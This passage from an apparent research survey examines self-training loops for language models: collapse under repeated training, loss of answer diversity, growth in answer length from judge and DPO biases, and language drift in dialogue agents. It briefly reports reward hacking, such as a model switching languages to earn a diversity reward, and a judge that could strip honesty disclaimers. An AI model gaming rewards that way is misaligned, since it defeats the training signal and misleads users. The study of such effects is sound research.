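Losing the human seed data can't be the only reason loops stopped improving in the 15-round runs. R-Zero had no human demonstrations to lose, yet it peaked in round 9 and then declined. Keeping the seed wasn't enough to prevent a decline either. SPIN is designed to use its dataset's answers as the preferred ones in every round, but it peaked in round 7 and then lost 10.1 points, more than twice as much as R-Zero. This larger loss doesn't show that keeping the seed did harm, because the two loops differ in many other ways.

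In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on a fixed set of competitive programming tasks, with an external program grading each answer as right or wrong. The share of tasks the model solved on its first attempt rose from 25 to 81 percent in 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. This was a single run, but Lin saw the same rise and fall in repeated shorter runs with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

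Lin's explanation for this collapse is that training first strengthens useful abilities the model already has, then narrows it around a few patterns that happen to earn rewards and overwrites its broader knowledge of programming. A shrinking range of questions can't explain the collapse, because the tasks never changed. A build-up of self-made wrong labels can't explain it either, because the labels didn't come from the model. The loop also didn't use preference pairs that could grow alike. Penalties for moving away from earlier weights did not prevent the collapse.

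Training with an external grader doesn't always lead to collapse, since Shafayat and colleagues' model kept improving when it trained on correct answers. The training method probably explains part of the difference. Lin used REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods, in chains of ten 20-step runs. Within each run, the 7-billion-parameter model lost about 17 points between its peak and the end. With GRPO, a newer method that compares each answer with others to the same task, the model lost about as much within each run but carried more of its gains into the next. The GRPO chains ended at 20.7 percent on average, compared with 11.8 percent for REINFORCE. Keeping the best version from each REINFORCE run and shortening the next run accordingly raised the REINFORCE average to 22.2 percent, although in only three chains.

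These results show that a loop can stall or collapse without first losing a human seed. They don't show whether losing the seed contributes to the problem in loops that have one. Testing that would require tracking both the scores and the seed's influence over many rounds of self-rewarding, which none of the experiments described here did.

Two remedies described above give some evidence that the starting point matters. Shafayat and colleagues stabilised training with labels from the starting model, and Wang, Wang and colleagues raised scores by using rejected answers from the seed-trained model. In both cases, an early model affected every later round. It may have helped because of what it had learned, or only because it stayed the same while everything else changed. R-Few, by Yu, Liang and colleagues, uses a similar fixed reference by keeping a few human examples in a loop like R-Zero's.

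A bound by Fu and colleagues gives one reason why a performance plateau can look like the starting model's influence fading. More rounds lower the bound only while the starting model's uncertainty still matters. After that, only more data per round can lower it further. The seed data's influence is separate from this uncertainty and can outlast it.

The causation could also run the other way, with a collapse destroying the seed's influence. If a model gives the same final answer to every mathematics problem, its answers no longer reflect what it learned from its seed data about solving them. Two runs from different seeds might even collapse onto the same answer, which would erase the difference between them.

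## Loss of output diversity

A model can get more questions right while its answers become more alike. If a habit learned from the seed disappears from those answers, training on them can no longer reinforce it in later rounds. But the answers could also become more alike by converging on the seed's habits, and most measures of diversity would look the same in both cases.

### What the common measures count

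Researchers usually sample several answers to the same question and compare them.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Counts the different sequences of n words, or divides that count by the number of all such sequences | Rewording looks like variety, and length changes the score |
| Self-BLEU | Averages how much each answer overlaps with the others in short word sequences, so lower means more varied | Rewording looks like variety |
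| Embedding distance | Turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then takes 1 minus the average cosine similarity | Two methods of solving one problem can look alike |
| Different correct solutions | Counts right answers that use different equations or methods | Style, and anything without a checkable answer |
| Entropy | Adds up −p log p over the kinds of answer, where p is the probability of each kind | Which kinds the model prefers |

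Length can make output look more or less diverse than it is, depending on the n-gram measure. The answer "85 F is 29.44 C" contains four different two-word sequences. "Thanks for asking! 85 F is 29.44 C. Hope that helps!" contains ten, although it adds no information. Dividing the number of different sequences by the total fixes this case, since five identical copies of either answer have a ratio of 0.2 (4 of 20, or 10 of 50). But the ratio can be lower for longer text that does add information. "Subtract 32 from 85, then multiply the result by 5 and divide the result by 9" repeats two of its sequences, so only 13 of 15 are different and its ratio is 0.87, compared with 1 for the short answer.

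*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) shows that the Distinct ratio drops sharply as text gets longer, in both artificial and natural language. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) finds that Self-BLEU depends much less on length. Entropy can also favour short text. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) tried an existing method that picks training pairs by entropy, and the preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. A model trained on those pairs could learn to write shorter stories as well as more varied ones. When they allowed only pairs whose lengths were within five words of each other, the average difference shrank to about one word.

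Measures based on words can miss a collapse in the diversity of meaning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to maximize a reward model's score. The average number of answers with different meanings fell from 5.28 to 2.08 per prompt, while the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9 to 92.8 percent. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the two kinds of measure moved in opposite directions in one version of Olmo 3, an open model. On story prompts, a length-adjusted n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over training, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

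The same problem affects generated questions. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels share few words but may need the same equations. R-Zero's questions grew more repetitive even as its word-overlap penalty fell, so *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) translates each question into a short program and compares the programs.

A fall in diversity can also be an improvement, if the answers that disappear are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues checked for this by measuring diversity among correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the fall remained, compared with less than 10 percent on one programming test.

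### How selection narrows the answers

Suppose a model always answers a question correctly, with a terse answer 50 percent of the time, a chatty one 30 percent and a playful one 20 percent. In each round, the model writes two answers, a judge keeps the one it scores higher, and the next model learns to reproduce the kept answers exactly. The judge scores terse answers slightly above chatty ones, and chatty ones slightly above playful ones.

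A terse answer wins if at least one of the two answers is terse, so the share of terse answers rises from 50 percent to 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent. A playful answer wins only when both are playful, so the share of playful answers falls from 20 percent to 0.2², or 4 percent. The next round samples from this narrower distribution.

| Round | Terse | Chatty | Playful | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 |
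| 1 | 75% | 21% | 4% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 93.8% | 6.1% | 0.2% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.4% | Under 0.001% | 0.03 |

The size of the judge's preference makes no difference here, because only the order of the scores matters. Writing more answers per question speeds up the narrowing. With four, the terse share would reach 94 percent after one round.

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) call this "selection-induced diversity collapse" in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. They point out that it also makes mistakes harder to undo. If the favoured answer is wrong, the model must generate the right one before training can reinforce it, and each round makes that less likely.

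Using an answer key instead of a judge also narrows the range of answers, though often more slowly. Suppose a model uses algebra on half its attempts and trial and error on the rest. Algebra gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, and trial and error 60 percent. If the loop keeps every correct solution and these success rates don't change, the ratio of algebra to trial and error grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. After five rounds, algebra makes up 88 percent of attempts, even though trial and error still gives the right answer 60 percent of the time.

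### Rising accuracy and falling variety

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, introduced the term *self-improvement reversal* for a rise in accuracy that comes with a decline in broader abilities. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and Python programming. Every loop began with SFT on the benchmark's own solutions. In later rounds, the model wrote 50 answers to each problem. One version used SFT on the correct answers, another used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and a third alternated between the two.

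Accuracy improved in all three versions. Mistral 7B scored 61.8 percent on school mathematics after the first SFT. In their best rounds, repeated SFT reached 68.9 percent, DPO 71.0 percent and the mixture 72.8 percent. Programming accuracy rose much less, from 35.2 percent to at most 37.0 percent.

Wu and colleagues then found that diversity in the Mistral models fell over the rounds in all three versions of the loop, whether they measured distinct n-grams, embedding distance or the share of distinct equations. Their main text describes the n-gram measure as a count, while their appendix defines it as a ratio. Changes in output length could have affected either one, but the other two measures also fell. Correct and incorrect answers both became more alike, so the loss did not come only from removing errors. DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than SFT did.

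Answer keys from the original benchmarks determined which answers counted as correct in every round. This human signal of correctness didn't protect variety. We would expect this from the algebra example, since grading against an answer key doesn't reward a second way of being right.

The loops mostly made the models better at choosing among answers they could already produce. Wu and colleagues collected the problems that the first model got wrong and a later model got right, both under greedy decoding. They then gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each problem, and it solved nearly all of them at least once. This is weak evidence on the general-knowledge test, where the model can guess among five options, but much stronger evidence for mathematics.

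To test the models on unfamiliar problems, they took those trained on school mathematics and gave them competition algebra at five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell over the rounds with SFT and with the mixture. With DPO it rose overall, but so did the gap between easy and hard problems, which they measured as

disparity = (accuracy on the easiest level − accuracy on the hardest) / accuracy on the easiest level

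The disparity alone doesn't establish their conclusion that DPO improved on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. If accuracy went from 50 to 60 percent on the easiest problems and stayed at 10 percent on the hardest, the disparity would still rise from 0.80 to 0.83.

When Wu and colleagues ran the mixed loop on a larger model, Llama 2 70B, its answers still became less varied, but its accuracy on the unfamiliar problems went up. A model can therefore lose diversity without losing the ability to handle new problems.

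### Keeping old answers and choosing varied ones

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tried to prevent the loss of diversity without giving up the gains. They trained Mistral 7B on school and competition mathematics for six rounds, using DPO and the benchmarks' answer keys. In the ordinary loop, diversity fell from round to round. It fell further when the model wrote 50 answers per question instead of 10, possibly because more answers give more usable training pairs, and so more training in each round.

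Correct answers to easy questions lost the most diversity. Over the rounds, diversity fell by 43.8 percent on questions the model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time, and by 19.7 percent on questions it answered correctly less than 20 percent of the time.

To preserve diversity, DIVE pools the answers from all previous rounds, so that the training pairs don't have to come from the latest and narrowest model. It also selects answers for variety, picking one at random and then repeatedly adding whichever remaining answer makes the selected set most diverse. This selection alone tended to pick strange, low-quality answers and could hurt accuracy, so Qin and colleagues first remove answers whose embeddings lie far from the rest.

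The table compares the ordinary loop with DIVE when the model writes 50 answers per question. Each column shows the most accurate round of its run, so the columns may come from different rounds.

| Measure | School mathematics, ordinary | School mathematics, DIVE | Competition mathematics, ordinary | Competition mathematics, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams, correct answers | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
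| Embedding distance, correct answers | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Right on a single attempt | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Right at least once in 50 attempts | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

The remedies did not lower single-attempt accuracy. The chance of at least one right answer in 50 attempts fell by 0.3 points in school mathematics and 2 points in competition mathematics. With only 10 answers per question, however, it rose by 3 points in competition mathematics, so there was no consistent drop.

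Most of the benefit came from selecting for variety. On school mathematics, selection alone raised the n-gram score from 0.309 to 0.440, while pooling alone raised it to 0.348. Pooling might still prolong the seed's influence, because the oldest answers in the pool come from the model that had just trained on the benchmark's solutions, and they remain available in every later round. Qin and colleagues didn't test for this.

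### Rewarding variety directly

A loop can also make variety part of the reward. DARLING, a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues, multiplies each answer's quality score by a diversity score, which is the share of the other answers that a trained classifier labels as different in meaning. In one of their examples, two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes and scores 2/3, while the remaining two jokes score 1. A "bug" joke with a quality of 0.9 would then earn 0.6, less than a unique joke with a quality of 0.7.

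With this reward, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 5.49 different answers per prompt, compared with 5.28 before training and 2.08 when trained for quality alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that quality also improved, with a length-controlled win rate of 55.2 percent, compared with 48.7 percent for the quality-only version.

The choice of diversity measure mattered. Rewarding unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings lowered the model's accuracy in competition mathematics to 22.5 percent, compared with 23.4 percent with no diversity reward. The model often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

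Zhou and colleagues show why a reward for correctness doesn't preserve variety by itself. Suppose there are two correct methods, which a model uses with probabilities p and 1 − p, and it earns 1 for any correct answer. Add a bonus of λ whenever two sampled answers use different methods. The expected reward is

1 + 2λp(1 − p)

Without the bonus, every value of p gives the same reward, so nothing stops the model from drifting to a single method. With any positive λ, the reward is highest when p is ½. The paper proves more generally that if the bonus is positive but small enough, the best possible model uses every correct method and never gives a wrong answer.

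Their own system, EVOL-RL, works without an answer key. It rewards answers that match the majority and, within both the majority and minority groups, gives more credit to unusual reasoning, but a minority answer can never earn more than a majority one. They compared it with plain majority voting by training Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. After plain voting, the model solved 16.7 percent of those problems whether it had one attempt or sixteen. On the 2025 problems, the share it solved at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 30.0 percent before training to 18.5 percent after plain voting, but rose to 42.0 percent after EVOL-RL.

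The novelty reward is only partly responsible for this result. EVOL-RL also includes an entropy bonus and a looser limit on how quickly rare, successful answers can gain probability. Removing the novelty reward lowered the result from 42.0 percent to 37.4 percent, but removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 27.8 percent.

Another approach is to spread the data across several models. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), a single small model trained on its own output did best for the first few rounds. After that, groups in which each model trained on a separate part of the group's output did better, and the best group size grew with the number of rounds.

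None of these methods is designed to preserve the variety that came from the seed data. A model could earn a diversity reward by using habits from pretraining, or new ones, while losing those it learned from the seed.

### Whether the model loses the seed or narrows onto it

A diversity score can't show whether narrowing removes the seed's influence. For example, one loop might start with a terse seed and another with a chatty one. If the first ends up 95 percent terse and the second 95 percent chatty, the seed's influence is very strong. If both end up 95 percent terse, the seed no longer influences this habit. Each loop has an entropy of 0.2 nats in both cases. The falling scores that Wu and colleagues and Qin and colleagues report fit either outcome. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their measures show that answers have narrowed but can't identify which perspectives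 have been lost.

Much of the narrowing may also happen before self-training starts. In experiments with Olmo 3, SFT on answers from just two teacher models removed 62 percent of the pretrained model's diversity. Further SFT on answers from more varied sources reduced that loss to 38 percent. SFT on a uniform seed could similarly narrow a model, and broader data could later restore some of the lost diversity.

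Which outputs disappear first should depend on the cause of the loss. Chance and imperfect copying threaten rare outputs, such as the uncommon English constructions described earlier, and *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) cites other work with the same pattern. Selection removes outputs that score badly, even common ones. In the example with three styles, a judge that preferred playful answers would raise their share from 20 percent to 36, 59 and then 83 percent.

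In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that a minority style can take over. They pretrained small models on mixtures of mathematics datasets with recognisable formats, then trained them with reinforcement learning and an answer key. In one run, 62 percent of the initial solutions followed the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28 percent followed TinyGSM's. TinyGSM's format took over almost completely within one pass through the problems. When they doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares were similar, but OpenMathInstruct1's format became dominant instead, even though TinyGSM-style solutions had been more accurate at the start.

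In most of the runs, the format that came to dominate was the one that had been most accurate after pretraining. Model size also mattered, since a larger model trained on one of the same mixtures came to favour solutions in ordinary language, which had been its rarest format. These mixtures were pretraining data and not a seed in the sense used here, but the runs show that a change in early data can decide which style survives, even when the change is barely visible in the model's initial answers.

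A style can also become more common without the model losing the alternatives. In a controlled experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to match each type of problem with the reasoning style that suited it. The share of each style in its answers then followed the share of each problem type in the training data. So a seed's style might seem to disappear only because the loop no longer includes tasks that call for it.

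Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide the best record of topic diversity in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*. They started with 639 command-line tasks for agents and had a fixed model rewrite them into harder ones over 15 rounds. They sorted the seed tasks into 19 subject categories and traced each later task to the category of its seed ancestor. Limits on how many tasks could come from one parent or category helped keep the mix broad.

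The evenness of the mix of task categories, measured as a form of entropy scaled from 0 to 1, hardly changed, going from 0.821 to 0.817. Yet the two smallest categories disappeared. Machine learning, with 0.3 percent of the seed tasks, was gone by round 5, and virtualisation, with 0.2 percent, by round 15. Those shares amount to about two tasks and one task, so chance could easily explain both losses. Another small category, education and games, grew from 1.3 to 2.8 percent. The model that wrote the tasks never trained on them, so these figures show how seed topics can disappear from a pool of tasks, but not whether a model forgets them.

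## Longer answers and drift from the style of the seed

The best-documented change of style in a self-training loop is that answers get longer. Yuan and colleagues measured average lengths of 1,092 for M1, 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3 on the questions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. All three models build on the same human demonstrations. The paper gives no unit, but it is almost certainly characters, the unit that a follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), uses for AlpacaEval lengths. If so, the averages are roughly 180, 260 and 425 words.

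The average answer grew by 42 percent in one round and 64 percent in the next, or about 53 percent a round. At that rate, four more rounds would bring it to nearly 14,000 characters, or about 2,300 words. Nobody ran those rounds, and the growth might have levelled off. But it could also compound, because the judge chooses among answers that the current model wrote. If the judge tends to pick the longer ones, the next model learns to write somewhat longer answers than the current model, however long those already are.

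The seed may still influence length despite this growth. Suppose the first models trained from two different seeds average 800 and 1,200 characters. If both grow by the same factor as Yuan and colleagues' models, 2.34 over two rounds, the gap between them widens from 400 characters to about 935. If the judge instead stops rewarding length at some point and both models settle at that length, the gap disappears. A single run from one seed can't distinguish between these outcomes.

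### Judges that favour length

People tend to pick the longer of two answers, and models that learn from their choices do the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) presents evidence of this from several human preference datasets, and cites a finding that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) comes close to isolating the judge's effect on length. When GPT-4o labelled the preference pairs, the trained model's answers were around 200 characters longer than when a simple rule based on model size determined the preferred answers.

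The scoring guide in Yuan and colleagues' loop probably added to the effect. It gives its early points for relevance and coverage, and a longer answer has more chances to earn the points for coverage. It mentions conciseness only at the fourth and fifth points. Yuan and colleagues also used Claude 2 as a second judge. During each training step, they saved the model every 200 updates and had Claude 2 compare its answers with the previous version's to decide when to stop, so any bias toward longer answers in Claude 2's comparisons could also have affected the result.

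### DPO's own push

DPO can make a model's answers much longer than the preferred answers it was trained on. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small model on human rankings of dialogue in which the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5 percent. The trained model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Its answers were longer when the penalty for diverging from the reference model was weaker.

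Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, trace this reliance on length to the loss, which adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token in the preferred answer by 0.02 relative to the reference model, and of each token in the rejected answer by 0.01. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, the difference between the sums is 4 − 1 = 3. If the lengths are swapped, the difference is 2 − 2 = 0, although the model favours the preferred answer by the same amount per token.

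Lu, Li and colleagues argue that pairs with a long preferred answer therefore dominate training. The argument isn't conclusive, because DPO also gives a pair less weight once the difference is large. But at the start of training every difference is zero, and a longer answer contributes more terms to the update. Their remedy, SamPO, randomly samples the same number of tokens from each answer, which makes the expected difference 1 in both cases above.

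Tests of that remedy have given conflicting results. Lu, Li and colleagues report that it makes answers clearly less wordy than DPO does. In *BA-DPO* (2026), which used a different set of human preferences, DPO added 96 tokens to the answers of a model with half a billion parameters and 68 to those of a model with 8 billion. SamPO's increases were 38 and 7 percent larger than DPO's. Park and colleagues' length penalty removed most of DPO's increase, but the model then favoured the shorter answer in pairs where people had not. The sum over tokens probably explains some but not all of why DPO's answers are long.

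Neither cause requires a model that judges itself. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports three rounds of DPO with a separate, fixed reward model. Average length grew from 1,376 characters to about 5,600, or roughly 60 percent a round, close to the pace in the self-rewarding loop. Researchers could tell the two causes apart in such a loop by training only on pairs of equal length. If the answers kept growing, the judge's preference between long and short answers could not be the reason.

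Whether self-training lengthens or shortens answers depends on the training loop. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token of a short correct answer counts for more than a token of a long correct one. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this favours short answers when a model is mostly right and long ones when it is mostly wrong. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes loops that shorten answers in models that fill in many words at once.

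### How much of the gain survives a correction for length

Yuan and colleagues report only raw win rates, which GPT-4's bias toward longer answers may inflate. AlpacaEval 2.0 now also offers a length-corrected rate. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), the benchmark fits a logistic regression with one term for answer quality and another for the difference in length, then sets the length term to zero. For example, if quality contributes −1.2 to the log odds of winning and extra length contributes +0.5, the raw win rate is 33 percent and the corrected rate is 23 percent.

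The comparison answers, from GPT-4 Turbo, average 2,049 characters. The correction therefore tends to raise the win rates of models that write less than that and lower those of models that write more. M1 wrote about half as much as GPT-4 Turbo and M3 about a quarter more, so the doubling of the raw win rate from M1 to M3 probably overstates the improvement, though the published figures aren't enough to calculate by how much.

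*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates for an ordinary self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table shows these results alongside those from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* for a self-rewarding loop with length control that started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Round | Length, no control | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Length, with control | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
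|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,549 | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,943 | 25.1% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 1,916 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,983 | 27.1% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 2,446 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 1,940 | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 2,871 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 1,967 | 34.6% | 34.9% |
| 4 | | | | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |

Without length control, the raw rate rose by 12.3 points but the corrected rate rose by only 0.5. The corrected rate improved in the first round, then fell while the raw rate kept rising. With length control, nearly all of the gain in the raw rate remained after correction.

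Results without a control aren't always so poor. In the four-round run by Wang, Wang and colleagues, answers grew from 1,324 to 1,882 characters but never became longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. The raw rate rose by 13.7 points and the corrected rate by 11.2, so about four-fifths of the gain remained after the correction. On the harder questions of Arena-Hard, the same model's answers ended up about 6 percent shorter than at the start, so even within one run the growth depended on the questions.

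### Choosing the shorter of two good answers

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* controls length through the way the loop picks its preference pairs. The model scores each answer 11 times and averages the scores. Answers whose averages fall in a band at the top count as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the preferred answer. The longest answer in a similar band at the bottom becomes the rejected one. A parameter ρ sets the width of the bands as a share of the score range. If the scores run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.3, the top band starts at 4.4, so a short answer that scored 4.5 would be preferred to a long one that scored 5.

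The raw win rate closely followed answer length when the researchers trained the same model with different values of ρ in the fourth round. With the control off, answers averaged 2,063 characters and the raw rate was 36.1 percent. With ρ at 0.3, they averaged 1,806 characters and the raw rate was 32.0 percent. The corrected rate was slightly higher for the shorter answers, at 35.8 percent, compared with 34.7 percent for the longer ones.

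Liu, Zhou and colleagues control length through the loss instead. They add 0.02 to DPO's margin for each token by which the preferred answer is longer. A preferred answer with 100 extra tokens starts with a margin of 2, so the pair counts as mostly learned already. One that is 100 tokens shorter starts at −2 and initially carries about seven times as much weight in training. With this penalty, average length stayed between 1,938 and 2,058 characters over three rounds, and the corrected win rate rose from 29.4 to 50.5 percent. Without it, the corrected rate ended at 45.5 percent, 12 points below the raw rate.

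The reward model in those runs was Starling-RM-34B. When *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used the same model to choose the pairs, the corrected rate did not improve in the first round, and the researchers suspect the model's length bias was the cause. A judge that strongly favors long answers may still be useful if another part of the loop limits length. *SERL* (2025), a later self-judging method, does this by giving a winning answer more credit the shorter it is compared with the loser.

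### Tone, vocabulary and punctuation

Much less is recorded about how other features of style change from round to round. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, tracked 17 features of style in five small pretrained models over eleven generations. Each model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens, trained on them, and repeated the process, with no judge and no human text after the start.

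In GPT-2, the smallest of the five, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" became 126 percent more common, and hedges such as "perhaps" 44 percent more common. Questions fell by 92 percent and passives by 56 percent. The text would have looked richer by some standard measures, such as the share of different words in a stretch of 100, which rose from 89 to 98 percent. Not all of these changes occurred in the other models, and in one of them questions became more common.

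Liu argues that a feature's grammatical depth predicts its decline better than its rarity does. This sits awkwardly with the experiment on natural and artificial text described earlier, in which rare constructions tended to disappear first. The two studies tracked different features, and some of Liu's depth ratings are debatable. He counts irregular past tenses like "went" as deeper than regular ones, on the grounds that they tend to turn up in more complex clauses. (Moving them down a level left the overall result significant.)

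Released models show some of the same habits, but not all. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with a baseline and found that all of them overused "However" at the start of sentences. But em dashes appeared at only 18 percent of the baseline rate, whereas they became 29 percent more common in Liu's GPT-2 runs.

Neither study compares a model with its seed demonstrations. Liu starts from the pretrained model's own text, and the 13 models are finished products with no record of their training rounds. Yuan and colleagues come closest. They mapped text embeddings and found that the seed demonstrations overlapped well with the examples M1 generated. But the map covers only the first batch of generated data, and embeddings don't separate style from subject.

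*Creative Priming* (2026) uses better measures of style, including the length of answers and sentences, the share of answers with headings, bold text or lists, and the frequency of common function words like "the" and "of". Function words depend little on the subject, which is why scholars have long used them to identify authors. The paper compares trained models with an untrained one on these measures, and one training method made answers terser in every respect and removed nearly all their formatting. Researchers could make the same comparison between a seed and each later round.

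### When the judge's taste replaces the seed's

A judge that picks the best answers in every round can override the style of the demonstrations. Suppose the judge always prefers answers with bullet points. After training on one seed, the model uses bullets in 10 percent of its answers, and after training on another, it uses them in 40 percent. In each round the model writes four answers to every question, and the next model is trained on the one the judge picks.

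| Round | First seed | Second seed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| 1 | 34% | 87% | 53 |
| 2 | 81% | 99.97% | 19 |
| 3 | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 0.1 |

The seed's influence on bullet points nearly doubles at first, but almost none is left after three rounds. A researcher who compared the two runs after only one round would conclude that the influence was growing.

The judge's standard may come partly from the seed, but not entirely. Yuan and colleagues' scoring guide gives a point to answers written "from an AI Assistant's perspective", which rewards that voice whether or not the human demonstrations use it.

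Judges can also develop unintended biases. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds a step in which the model compares two of its own judgements of an answer, then trains on the one it prefers. At first it chose the judgement that gave the answer the higher score 63 percent of the time, but after one round this rose to 98 percent. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of five within two rounds, which left less room to tell good answers from better ones.

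The model may also be biased toward its own writing. In ordinary self-rewarding, the same model writes and judges all the candidates, so a general bias toward its own text would not favour any candidate over the others. A bias toward its most *typical* text would favour some of them, and would entrench the model's existing style, much as sharpening does. That could preserve the seed's style instead of replacing it.

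The effect could be the opposite in Wang, Wang and colleagues' variant, where the current model scores both its own answers and those of the first model, which was trained on the seed data. If the current model favoured its own style, it would give the seed's style lower scores in every round. The variant still beat ordinary self-rewarding when an outside judge did the scoring, so its higher win rates don't depend on this favouritism, but win rates don't measure changes in style.

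### Language drift in dialogue agents

Years earlier, researchers saw a similar problem, called *language drift*, in agents that learned to solve tasks by talking to each other. The agents first trained on human language and then only on success at the task. They got better at the task, but their language moved away from ordinary usage. For example, "is it a cat?" might become "is cat?".

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) studied drift with a translation game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. One agent translated a French caption into English, and a second translated the English into German. Both had learned from human translations, but the game rewarded only the quality of the German. Quality was measured in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. Ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English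 score by 10.2. The English filled up with repeated full stops and invented words like "cfighting". The English messages also tended to grow longer as they drifted. Limiting their length slowed the decline, but the English score still fell by 6 points.

The English in this game and the seed's style in a self-rewarding loop both come from human examples at the start. After that, the model learns only from a score that measures something else.

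*Seeded iterated learning* counters the drift by alternating between training on the game and imitation. In each round, a copy of the student agent, called the teacher, trains on the game for a while and then translates a batch of captions. The student learns to imitate those translations for a limited number of steps and goes on to the next round. Because the imitation is brief, the student tends to pick up the regular parts of the teacher's language and miss its quirks. In most rounds the student's English was more natural than its teacher's, as measured by a separate language model. The German score improved by 12.6 points, and the English score held steady. No human English entered the loop after the initial training.

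The method held the drift back without removing its cause. When Lu, Singhal and colleagues switched it off after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went back to ordinary training, the English score began to fall sharply each time. It also left errors in rare words. The sentences became more fluent but no more faithful, since a program that matched captions to pictures did no better with them than before.

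In a simpler game with an artificial language, students that copied the teacher's full probabilities, not just its chosen words, lost more of the original language the longer they imitated. This is consistent with the idea that a student preserves the language by learning only part of what its teacher does.

### Whether leaving the seed's style is a loss

A developer might reply that the seed's style was never the goal. A few thousand demonstrations by volunteers are bound to be uneven, and a longer answer may contain more. Some evidence supports this view. In a blind test on 50 requests, Yuan and colleagues' later models had a larger advantage over the model trained on demonstrations alone, although the authors did the judging themselves, and human judges also like long answers. Zhou, Guo and colleagues' improved method lengthened a weaker model's answers from 953 to 1,941 characters, while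 its length-corrected win rate rose from 10.8 to 24.9 percent. Removing length bias can also go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which balancing the training data for length more than doubled a reward model's failures on questions where people wanted the longer answer.

Letting answers grow without limit is harder to justify. The 5,600-character answers in Liu, Zhou and colleagues' uncontrolled loop contained meaningless repetition, and the model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.59 to 6.41 out of ten.

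To settle such cases, researchers can vary the style while keeping the content fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests length this way, giving each mathematics question a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and a wrong answer. A reward model may score either correct answer higher than the other, but it should not score a wrong answer above a correct one because of its length. The same method could test whether a reward model favors headings, warmth or confidence.

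Some features of style are harder to separate from content. In the example about commuters in Southampton, a judge that rewards specific detail could well score the exact but possibly invented percentages above the disclaimer about having no current data. A loop with such a judge would remove the disclaimer as if it were only a stylistic habit, making the model's answers less honest about gaps in its knowledge.

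## What changes when human examples are put back into the loop

Researchers have tested what a self-training loop loses without human data by putting some back, in amounts ranging from 500 mathematics questions to a pool of 24 million items. Scores usually rose or held up for longer. But researchers often made other improvements to the loop at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the human data helped.

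### What can go back

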